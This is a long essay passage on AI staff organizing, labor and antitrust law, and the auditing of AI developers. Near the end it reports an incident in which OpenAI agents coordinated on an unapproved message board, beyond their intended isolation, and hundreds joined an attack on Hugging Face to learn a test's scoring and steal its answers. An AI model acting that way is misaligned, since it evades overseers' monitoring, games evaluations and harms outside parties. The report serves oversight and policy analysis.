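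So far the campaign has mostly been about facts the press had already published. Staff objected to the Pentagon deal within days of its announcement. Liguori has said she learned about Nimbus in 2024, when Google fired American employees who had protested against it. Much of what the public knows about that contract comes from documents journalists obtained, including a draft bill for consulting work for Israel's defense ministry and an email in which a Google lawyer described the weak position the company would be in. TIME, which published the draft, said it had found no evidence that the ministry used Google's cloud for targeting.

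The campaign's clearest disclosures came from people who were leaving. Turner wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign a classified deal, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Liguori published DeepMind's employment contract for researchers, which bars them for life from sharing negative opinions about the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend that clause for existing contracts too. As at OpenAI in 2024, publicity seems to have prompted this without an order from a regulator, and Google had not yet recognized any union.

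Liguori told the BBC that colleagues were afraid of retaliation and felt watched. A union could represent workers whom the company disciplines, and could raise concerns in its own name so that no worker has to be identified. That could bring out information that now stays inside the company, such as tests showing that a model makes too many mistakes for military use.

Recognition would also give the union a limited legal right to information. British employers must give a recognized union the information it needs for bargaining, but only on the subjects covered by the recognition. They need not disclose information if doing so would harm national security or if someone gave it to the company in confidence. The union would be entitled to salary data, but almost certainly not to the terms of a classified contract.

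Google itself may not know some of the most important facts, because it has a limited view of how the Pentagon uses Gemini on classified networks. Any employee with clearance to know more could be committing a crime by telling a union official. Liguori says she is sure that Gemini has been used in war, but that staff have no exact list of its applications.

An ethics body with access to contracts and test results would do more to uncover hidden problems than union recognition alone. The right to refuse could also help if Google had to tell people what a project was for before asking them to join it. Staff would then learn about a military use while they could still object, rather than after Google had signed. The Central Arbitration Committee cannot order either measure.

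## Letters, resignations and staff organizing at US AI companies

While DeepMind's staff in London are seeking formal union recognition, staff at US AI companies have mostly relied on open letters, public resignations and informal groups. These are quicker to organize but give staff no right to negotiate. The biggest victory for US staff so far was getting OpenAI's chief executive reinstated after the board dismissed him.

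### November 2023: staff against the board

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. He returned less than a week after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

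The OpenAI staff who signed had more leverage than any other group of AI staff has shown. They agreed on one demand, they had jobs available elsewhere, and OpenAI would have been worth very little without them. But they used that leverage against the board, which was responsible for overseeing Altman. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, said in 2024 that two executives had brought the board evidence about his conduct. If so, insiders had reported to a body with the power to act, and it had acted. The board told staff almost nothing about its reasons, so most of those who signed had to judge the decision without the evidence. A law firm later concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

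Staff also stood to lose money, because Altman's dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many employees were loyal to him, others feared the company would collapse, and some reportedly felt pressure from colleagues to sign. All of these motives favored signing. A demand to delay a launch for safety reasons would set many employees' financial interests against their conscience, so the 2023 letter is weak evidence of how many would threaten to leave over such a demand.

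### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they do not ask any company to slow down now.

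Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the open letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic signed, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

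Anthropic said it supported the petition. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that OpenAI agreed the world might one day need to pace AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said his company had helped shape the wording. The petition may be good lobbying, but staff can hardly use it as a check on a chief executive who has signed it. Despite the companies' support, 267 of the first day's signatories withheld their names.

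The signatories also disagreed with one another. *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, in The Decoder, describes a Google researcher who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government intervened. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, complained that the text understated the danger, though stronger wording would probably have attracted fewer signatures.

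The letter showed how many people, and how many senior ones, would publicly support preparing for a slowdown. It disclosed no incident or test result. The next day, Altman said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. But Dugan writes in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that by October the US government had dismissed calls for global governance of AI.

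### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee and resigned six weeks later, on September 8. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he raised his concerns with managers at Anthropic and considered moving to a safety role, but felt that even this would make him "complicit in the race".

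He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The thread drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Within days, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google, who both worked on safety, said they were resigning too.

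Coxon released no document or test result. His main factual claim was that executives and senior researchers who sounded measured in public were frightened in private. Colleagues made the claim more credible by confirming it under their own names, but the fear was already known. Amodei had said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going very badly. In a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times, one Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon "took the group chat public".

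Politicians responded quickly. Senators Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders, who rarely agree, both called the danger serious. A week after the resignation, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). In November, lawmakers formed a bipartisan caucus on AI safety (Wheatley, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*, 2026). But in December, AP still expected legislation to be hard to pass (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026), and Lau and colleagues describe incoming Democratic leaders as divided over whether to create a special AI committee.

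That week, Altman also told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and on September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Coxon may have hastened these statements, but both companies had already moved in that direction. Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June, and Altman had talked about pacing after the Hugging Face attack. Gioino (2026) similarly argues in *After a decade of failed bills and three years of resignations* that the resignation did not start the fight in Washington, but that officials of both parties stopped keeping quiet about it.

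On October 5 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told the New York City Council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent representatives after the council speaker, Julie Menin, warned that she could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. When lawmakers asked about the three researchers OpenAI had just dismissed, the company's representative said she had not been involved in the decision. Menin has proposed paying whistleblowers a share of the fines recovered from AI companies.

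Menin also rejected the idea that AI companies could regulate themselves. Mint's *‘They want to slow down’* reports that three weeks earlier, Coxon had suggested letting the leading companies do so while Congress worked on a long-term framework, because he believed their leaders wanted to slow down. Coxon's work gave him good evidence of what his colleagues feared, but no special expertise in which law would help.

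### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Two days after Coxon resigned, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments", and Mishkin urged those who stayed in their jobs to consider how to use their leverage. The coalition does not appear to have published inside information or won a concession in its own name by early December.

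Less formal pressure may have achieved more. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Staff also say they helped persuade OpenAI to work with state lawmakers instead of resisting regulation. OpenAI attributes its policy positions to what it sees in its own technology, and people close to the companies cite political backlash and safety incidents as factors. Staff have reason to exaggerate their influence, and executives have reason to deny it.

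### Scott Alexander's case for organizing

In November 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that safety-minded AI staff should organize. He said they would not need a recognized union, because US law protects informal groups and skilled researchers are so scarce that companies would want to negotiate anyway. He also argued that many safety demands are about working conditions too, and that staff could strike over the others if they accepted the risk of dismissal.

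He also thinks a staff organization could make an employer's promises more credible. If OpenAI committed to hiring outside evaluators by a certain date, staff could investigate and complain publicly if it missed the deadline. This might appeal even to employees who trust their executives, since outsiders have little reason to believe a promise that nobody can enforce.

### What the law protects

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even without a union election. Two people are enough, and one may be enough if she is trying to start group action or passing on a group's complaint. If a company fires employees for discussing pay, workload or unfair dismissals, they have six months to complain to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which can order reinstatement and back pay.

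Legal protection also depends on the group's purpose. In 1980 a federal appeals court protected a nurse who helped write a critical report for her hospital's accreditors, partly because the report dealt with understaffing. In 2004 the NLRB denied protection to nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because their concern was for the residents. An AI safety team that protests against having to test a model in three days has a fairly strong claim to protection, but a team whose only complaint is that the model could help terrorists probably does not.

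Alexander's strongest example is researchers who object to AI taking over their work, because they are defending their jobs even if they also fear losing control of AI. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that the National Labor Relations Act can also protect appeals to legislators about workers' interests. A joint letter asking Congress to protect AI whistleblowers would therefore have a good claim to protection. Pacing the Frontier has a weaker claim because it does not mention jobs or working conditions.

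Staff can lose their legal protection against dismissal if they publicly criticize their employer. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a contract dispute, distributed leaflets attacking their station's programs without mentioning the dispute. A researcher who publicly calls her employer's model dangerous should therefore explain any connection between her criticism and her working conditions.

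Alexander suggests that staff could refuse to build a model whose reasoning is hard to monitor. But refusing one assignment while continuing to do other paid work is generally a partial strike, which the act does not protect. Even in a protected strike over pay or conditions, the company can hire permanent replacements, although strikers keep a right to return when suitable jobs open up. Employees who strike without protection risk losing their unvested shares, and some would also risk losing their visas.

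### Who is left out

The act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgment to hire, discipline, assign or direct others on the employer's behalf. Many of the best-known signatories of Pacing the Frontier are plainly supervisors or executives, and their companies could fire them for joining a strike. Job titles do not reliably show who is a supervisor, because "Member of Technical Staff", which many signatories use, could describe either a researcher who works alone or one who runs a team.

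Courts also exclude managerial employees, who make or carry out company policy using their own discretion. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court put a university's full-time professors in this category because they largely decided what the university taught, how it graded students and whom it admitted. The Court distinguished them from professionals who only use their expertise on assigned projects. A researcher who tests a model for dangerous capabilities is probably protected, while one who helps decide whether to release it may not be.

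Giving staff real authority over safety may weaken their legal right to organize against dangerous decisions. If a company let a committee of researchers veto launches, it could argue that the researchers had become managers and lost the protection of the National Labor Relations Act.

### What a company would have to negotiate

An informal group of workers can make demands, but the company has no duty to bargain with it. If a majority of a suitable group of workers choose a union, the company must bargain in good faith over pay, hours and other conditions of employment, but does not have to agree to anything.

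*First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981) limits what employers must bargain over with unions. A cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed the staff who worked there. The Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects of the decision, such as severance, but not over the decision itself. The Court also mentioned product type and design as choices with only an indirect effect on employment. The design of an AI model seems to fit that description closely.

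The table applies these rules to demands that AI staff might make. The NLRB and the courts have not ruled on most of these demands for AI companies.

| Demand | Protected if staff act together? | Must the company bargain with a recognized union? |
|---|---|---|
| Fair procedures before dismissal | Yes | Yes |
| More staff for an overworked safety team | Probably | Over workload, but perhaps not the team's budget |
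| Severance if AI replaces researchers | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on automating researchers' jobs | Probably | Uncertain |
| Outside audits of models | Doubtful | Probably not |
| A ban on hard-to-monitor designs | Doubtful | Almost certainly not |

A union can raise other subjects, but it cannot make an agreement conditional on them. Formal recognition could therefore make it harder for staff to press the safety demands that led them to organize. Safety committees at AI companies, modeled on the miners' committees, would have the same problem, because a company would have to discuss laboratory hazards to its staff but probably not the dangers its models posed to people outside the company.

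A sympathetic company might offer to set up a staff safety council itself. The act forbids employers from dominating or financing an organization in which employees deal with management over working conditions. If OpenAI chose a council's members and agenda and let it negotiate over workload or discipline, the council would probably be illegal. A council that discussed only model safety would be easier to defend, but its members' complaints would be less likely to qualify for protection.

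### Coordination across companies

Alexander's boldest proposal is for staff at rival companies to make deals that their executives cannot. If Altman said OpenAI had to adopt a hard-to-monitor design before Anthropic did, OpenAI's staff could ask Anthropic's staff to join them in striking against the design. Antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, and two people told the New York Times that the companies feared legal trouble if they agreed among themselves to slow down.

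Labor has two exemptions from antitrust law, but they are narrower than Alexander's plan requires. The first lets workers organize and strike in their own interest as long as they do not combine with businesses or other non-labor groups. Under the second, courts exempt many agreements that unions reach with employers through collective bargaining. Both mainly concern wages and working conditions, so a court might well refuse to apply them to a deal over which models companies can build.

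In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a small coal company claimed that the miners' union had agreed with large operators to impose high wages on small ones and drive them out of business. The Supreme Court held that a union can seek the same terms from every employer on its own initiative, but loses its antitrust exemption if it agrees with one group of employers to impose terms on others. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would be safest making similar demands independently. If Altman encouraged his staff to arrange a strike at Anthropic, the plan would look much more like the one alleged in *Pennington*.

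A safety motive might not help against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Alexander admits his example may be on the edge of legality but expects any sanctions to be weak. That is too optimistic, because people harmed by an antitrust violation can sue for three times their losses.

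In Pennington, the Court also held that competitors do not break antitrust law by jointly lobbying officials, even if they hope to weaken a rival. Staff and companies can therefore ask the government together for a slowdown that they could not safely arrange themselves. Pacing the Frontier, for example, asked for tools to make a slowdown possible.

### How much leverage researchers have

Alexander bases his argument more on the scarcity of leading researchers than on the law. He argues that if a dozen of them threaten to leave, the company will negotiate whether or not the law requires it to. Competition for talent has pushed a few researchers' pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritize safety to keep their best people.

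The effect of a threat to leave depends on who makes it. Coxon helped train new models, so a company that lost enough people like him would have to slow down. If only safety researchers went on strike, the company could keep training models with fewer people checking them. The most valuable researchers also tend to have the most equity and are more likely to count as supervisors.

AI may weaken the leverage of letters, resignations and staff organizing. Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80% of its code, and Alexander thinks AI could start making researchers obsolete as soon as 2027. Suppose a company has 150 researchers and needs 100 to keep a project going. A strike by 51 would stop it. If AI tools reduce the number needed to 30, organizers would have to persuade 121. Writing code is only part of research, so the timing is uncertain, but the possibility is a good reason to organize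 early.

Staff also disagree about what to ask for. Some signatories of the July letter wanted to slow down urgently, others wanted only the option to slow down, and most employees did not sign. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* notes that white-collar staff in Silicon Valley have largely stayed out of organized labor. A campaign against unfair dismissals or for better whistleblower protection could probably attract more colleagues than one for a pause, and the law would protect it better.

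### Leaving or staying

Coxon thought even safety work at Anthropic would help the company race ahead. Hubinger, who shares much of Coxon's fear, stayed and said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. People who leave can speak more freely and deprive the company of their skills. Those who stay can object to later decisions, but their shares give them a reason to believe staying is right.

A threat to resign may achieve more than a resignation, because the company can still do something to keep the employee. But the threat has to be credible, and the company may let her go. If several employees make the threat together, the company stands to lose more and will find it harder to blame one difficult employee.

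An employee with evidence of a particular danger usually has more reason to stay than one who objects to the company's whole business. She can report the danger to a public authority and may learn whether her managers fixed it. However, Alexander warns that companies can check how often each employee opened a document that later leaked, and that someone who complains internally and then reports the problem outside the company is easy to identify. He recommends Psst, a nonprofit that gives tech workers legal advice. An employee would be wise to talk to a lawyer before her first complaint, while she can still choose whom to tell first.

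## Private certification: from factory audits to auditors of AI developers

Staff who report a danger or organize against it usually take a personal risk. Private certification could let outsiders learn about a company's safety without its staff having to accuse it. Clothing retailers and pollution regulators have relied on private auditors for decades, and California and Illinois now have laws about auditors of AI developers. But the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors hired this way often filed false reports, and they were much more honest when someone else assigned and paid them.

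### A standard, a certifier, a fee and a reward

In market-based certification, a company pays a certifier to check whether it meets a standard, such as a rule that a factory must have working fire exits. Retailers may refuse to buy from uncertified factories, insurers may charge certified companies less, and a law may give those companies an advantage in court.

The main attraction of private certification is that the government does not have to employ all the experts or keep rewriting the tests. Fathom, an organization that campaigns for independent verification of AI, argues that AI changes faster than any law can. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for what happens in the real world.

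Certification works best when the people who rely on a certificate lose money if it is wrong. In the 1890s, fire insurers in Chicago helped fund the electrical testing laboratory that became UL. If the laboratory passed a dangerous lamp, the insurers had to pay for any fires it caused. The lamp's manufacturer would have benefited from the certificate whether or not the lamp was safe. If manufacturers can choose among certifiers, they have a reason to avoid the strictest one. A certifier that depends on repeat business may then resolve doubtful cases in its clients' favor, even if it takes no bribes.

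Credit ratings have a similar problem, because companies that issue bonds commonly pay the agencies that rate them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers seemed to have more business at stake. The conflict was more direct in Boeing's delegated certification, because Boeing's own employees checked the aircraft.

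### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could cause serious pollution have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the usual system, the factory hires an auditor, who is supposed to visit in three different seasons, measure pollutants in the air and water, and report the results to the state regulator. The rules looked strict on paper. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

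Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements. A proper audit of a textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but factories that reported what they had paid put the average at about 24,000, and people in the industry said a report could cost as little as 10,000 (about $200). The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

Duflo and her co-authors worked with the regulator to test a different system. They studied 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 to use the new system for two years, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

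- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and each factory had to use the auditor it got.
- A central fund paid the auditors. In the first year they received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the average cost of doing the work properly and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
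- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of factories under the old system, where 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were only just below it, perhaps because much lower ones would have looked suspicious. False reports of this kind were 80% less common under the new system.

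Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the factories with the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Factories under the new system also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audit visits. The reduction was modest compared with the differences between factories, but it came mainly from the dirtiest ones. They faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit. Honest audits would probably have achieved much less without a regulator willing to act on them.

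Because the four changes were made together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another. If nobody repeated the readings, a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. Auditors would also want a reputation for leniency if factories still hired them, even if someone sometimes checked their work. The researchers also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

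A regulator could easily copy some of the system for AI by collecting a fee from each developer, choosing the auditors and paying them itself. Assigning auditors at random would be harder at first, because few organizations have the skills to audit a frontier developer. Repeating the measurements would also be harder. Two laboratories that test the same wastewater should get similar results, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model can help make a weapon because one tried harder to get that help from it. Still, a second team could rerun a sample of the first team's tests on the same model to check whether the first team reported its results accurately.

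### A certified factory in Karachi

On September 11, 2012, a fire killed more than 250 people at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan. Barred windows and locked exits trapped many of them. About three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions, including health and safety. The Italian company RINA issued the certificate after a local firm inspected the factory on RINA's behalf. The factory's main customer was KiK, a German discount retailer.

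In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of setting the fire as part of an extortion attempt. The arson does not explain why so many workers could not get out, a problem that a competent safety inspection should have found.

A single disaster is weak evidence of how often certificates are wrong. Short, Toffel and Hugill provided broader evidence in 2016 by analyzing nearly 17,000 audits of factories in global supply chains. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when they had audited the same factory before, and when the audit team had less experience or training. These are correlations, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways, but the result about payment fits the Gujarat experiment.

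Talking to workers in private may also uncover more. In 2007 Niklas Egels-Zandén published a study of nine Chinese toy factories that supplied Swedish retailers, based on unannounced interviews with employees away from their workplaces. All nine had broken some of the retailers' rules, and more than two-thirds had broken most of them. The factories had hidden this from the retailers' monitors.

The study was small, and its interviews were unlike an ordinary audit in several ways, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from privacy. Still, privacy plausibly matters a great deal. An inspector can see that a fire exit is open on the day he visits, but he needs a worker to tell him that it is locked whenever he isn't there, and few workers would do that with their manager in the room.

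### Illinois: a required audit

California, New York and Illinois have very similar laws on frontier AI, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), but Illinois stands out for its audit requirement. From January 1, 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large frontier developers, which it defines as California does, to hire an independent auditor every year.

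The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's main safety and transparency rules, including the duty to follow its own published safety framework. An audit could therefore catch a developer that promised to test a model for a certain danger but skipped the test. The auditor would not have to decide whether the promised test was good enough.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor may still be lenient to keep the client for the next year. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including access to people with expertise in AI safety, but does not need a license. The act sets no penalty for a careless auditor, but a developer that fails to get an audit can owe up to $1 million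 for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking and copying. The act does not explicitly give the auditor a right to interview staff, but an auditor could argue that it needs interviews because its report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

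Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also has to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Those offices can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact what they see to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe and justify any redactions in the published version, as far as secrecy allows.

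The state could receive a report that omits the most alarming finding. The developer must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use and five years after that. A court might order the developer to hand it over, but officials would first have to suspect that the missing passages were important. The act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some.

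### California: rules for auditors

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on September 9, 2026. The first, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), will require anyone who sells audits of compliance with California's AI laws to register with the state, starting in January 2029. To register, auditors pay a fee and submit information about their credentials, standards and methods, but they don't take an exam. The state publishes a notice that it does not endorse them.

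Registered auditors will have to stay independent of the companies they assess. They cannot audit their own work, or assign an audit to anyone who had significant responsibility for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors cannot look for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from taking a job there for a year afterward. The final law dropped that ban, so an auditor who hopes to work for an AI developer can sign a favorable report and apply for a job the next day. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

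The law also requires auditors to disclose any important gaps in the evidence or access they had, so a company that withholds records cannot present the audit as complete. But the auditor gives its report to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

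The other law lets the state designate expert auditors, called independent verification organizations, to assess the risks of AI systems. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state has until January 2028 to decide how organizations qualify and when they can lose their status. The companies they assess may pay them market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The law gives them no right to demand access. They must report annually on their methods and funding, but not on what they found at individual developers.

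Hiring one of these organizations is voluntary, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. Developers that do so also get less legal protection than supporters once hoped. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the 2025 version might have given certified developers an affirmative defense, which can defeat a lawsuit even if the plaintiff's claims are true. The final law makes an audit under a recognized standard relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a lawsuit.

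That change probably makes developers less interested in certification, but it was the right choice. Without it, victims of a disaster could have lost their case because the developer had found a lenient certifier. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source, and the market Fathom prefers can work only if a certificate is worth paying for. Customers or insurers may have to provide the incentive that the legislature removed.

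California and Illinois have each solved a different part of the problem. California will register auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire them. Illinois will make developers hire auditors, who do not have to register with anyone.

### Licensed verifiers and the White House accord

Congress is considering a system with stronger control over the auditors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, would require two kinds of outside review. In one, which is close to the Illinois system, developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety frameworks. This requirement would apply to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million in that time.

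The largest developers, those with at least $10 billion in AI development spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, would also need an assessment by a licensed verification organization. The verifier would have to judge whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards were good enough, so a developer could not pass by perfectly following a weak framework. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, likes this approach because it does not fix detailed technical standards in law.

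The bill defines "good enough" as safeguards that leave the model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. This is a hard judgment for a private organization to make. Suppose a model could speed up medical research but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone start a pandemic. Experts could agree on both and still disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risk.

An Under Secretary of Commerce would license the verifiers after finding that they were independent of the AI industry and had adequate methods. They would have to disclose their funding sources. The Under Secretary would revoke a verifier's license if it misled the government, lost its independence or used obsolete methods. A verifier would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient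 fix that the developer failed to make.

This gives verifiers a strong reason to put their doubts in writing. It may also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to spot. The government can revoke a verifier's license for missing a problem only if it learns about the problem, and if no disaster has occurred, it may need an insider to point it out.

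The bill has Republican and Democratic sponsors, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed it as pending in a House committee in September. Trahan was still revising it in November, so its terms may change. If it becomes law, Illinois could let developers satisfy its own act by meeting federal requirements that are at least as strict.

The White House has preferred a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. AP described it as an agreement to "self-police". Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that ignored its auditor, or replaced a strict one with a lenient one, would risk embarrassment but not a legal penalty under the accord.

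| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Who approves the auditor | Penalty for a bad auditor | What the auditor can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | Developer | Nobody | None in the act | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules |
| California's AB 1405, from 2029 | Normally the developer | State registers auditors without endorsing them | Removal from the registry | No right of access, but the auditor must disclose gaps |
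| California's SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an assessment | State designates organizations | Loss of designation | No right of access |
| FRONTIER Act's verifiers (not yet law) | Developer needs a licensed verifier, which must disclose its funding | Commerce Department | Loss of license | Must assess the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards |
| White House accord | No legal rule | No legal rule | None | No legal right of access |

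None of these arrangements follows the Gujarat model of having someone other than the audited company assign and pay the auditor. When Duflo and colleagues published their results in 2013, they knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules would come closest, because a verifier could lose its business for being too lenient.

### Evaluators inside the company

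An annual auditor sees a company briefly and may have to rely on records the company prepares. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing access to a developer's staff, systems and records. Such an evaluator could follow a model through development and ask about a problem before the developer has decided how to describe it.

In his September 12 essay on slowing AI progress, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators even if its competitors did not. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's arrangement with METR followed in October and gives METR staff employee-like access. OpenAI's arrangement, a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, allows redactions.

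METR has long said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to their models. Refusing payment reduces the conflict of interest but does not eliminate it, because the developer invites the evaluator and can normally end the arrangement. An evaluator that publishes harsh criticism may lose the access it depends on, so it may be tempted to soften its public statements. A law that guaranteed access would reduce that pressure.

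Because Anthropic excluded model architectures, METR might notice that a model's written reasoning had become less informative but be unable to find out why.

Redactions cause a similar difficulty, because the reader doesn't know what the company has removed. A sensible compromise would be to let the evaluator see the full text and state publicly whether the redactions change its conclusions. If the company removes material before the evaluator sees it, a third party with no stake in the company could check whether the removal was justified.

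### What access revealed about the Hugging Face attack

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face illustrates what outsiders can learn with good access. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents were probably responsible. On August 26, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on the attack.

METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, although the company had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, and only secondarily to steal the answers.

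Hugging Face could not have learned most of this from its own systems. It could look for signs of a break-in, but OpenAI had the records of what the agents wrote to each other beforehand. An auditor who only compared OpenAI's policies with its safety framework would probably have missed the message board too. Because outsiders had access to the raw records, they could describe the scale of the failure and offer an explanation, which should help other developers prevent similar failures.

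But METR was studying how the agents behaved, and the agents' messages could not show what executives had known. The two employees' reported warnings about poor monitoring became public through the New York Times. An investigator would need emails, meeting notes or the employees' own accounts to establish whether executives had received the warnings.

The investigation also concerned an incident that another company had already made public. An outside team allowed to examine one incident may learn nothing about others, such as the more than 80 losses of control that California alleges, unless the company or an employee volunteers the information.

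### Why auditors need staff who will talk

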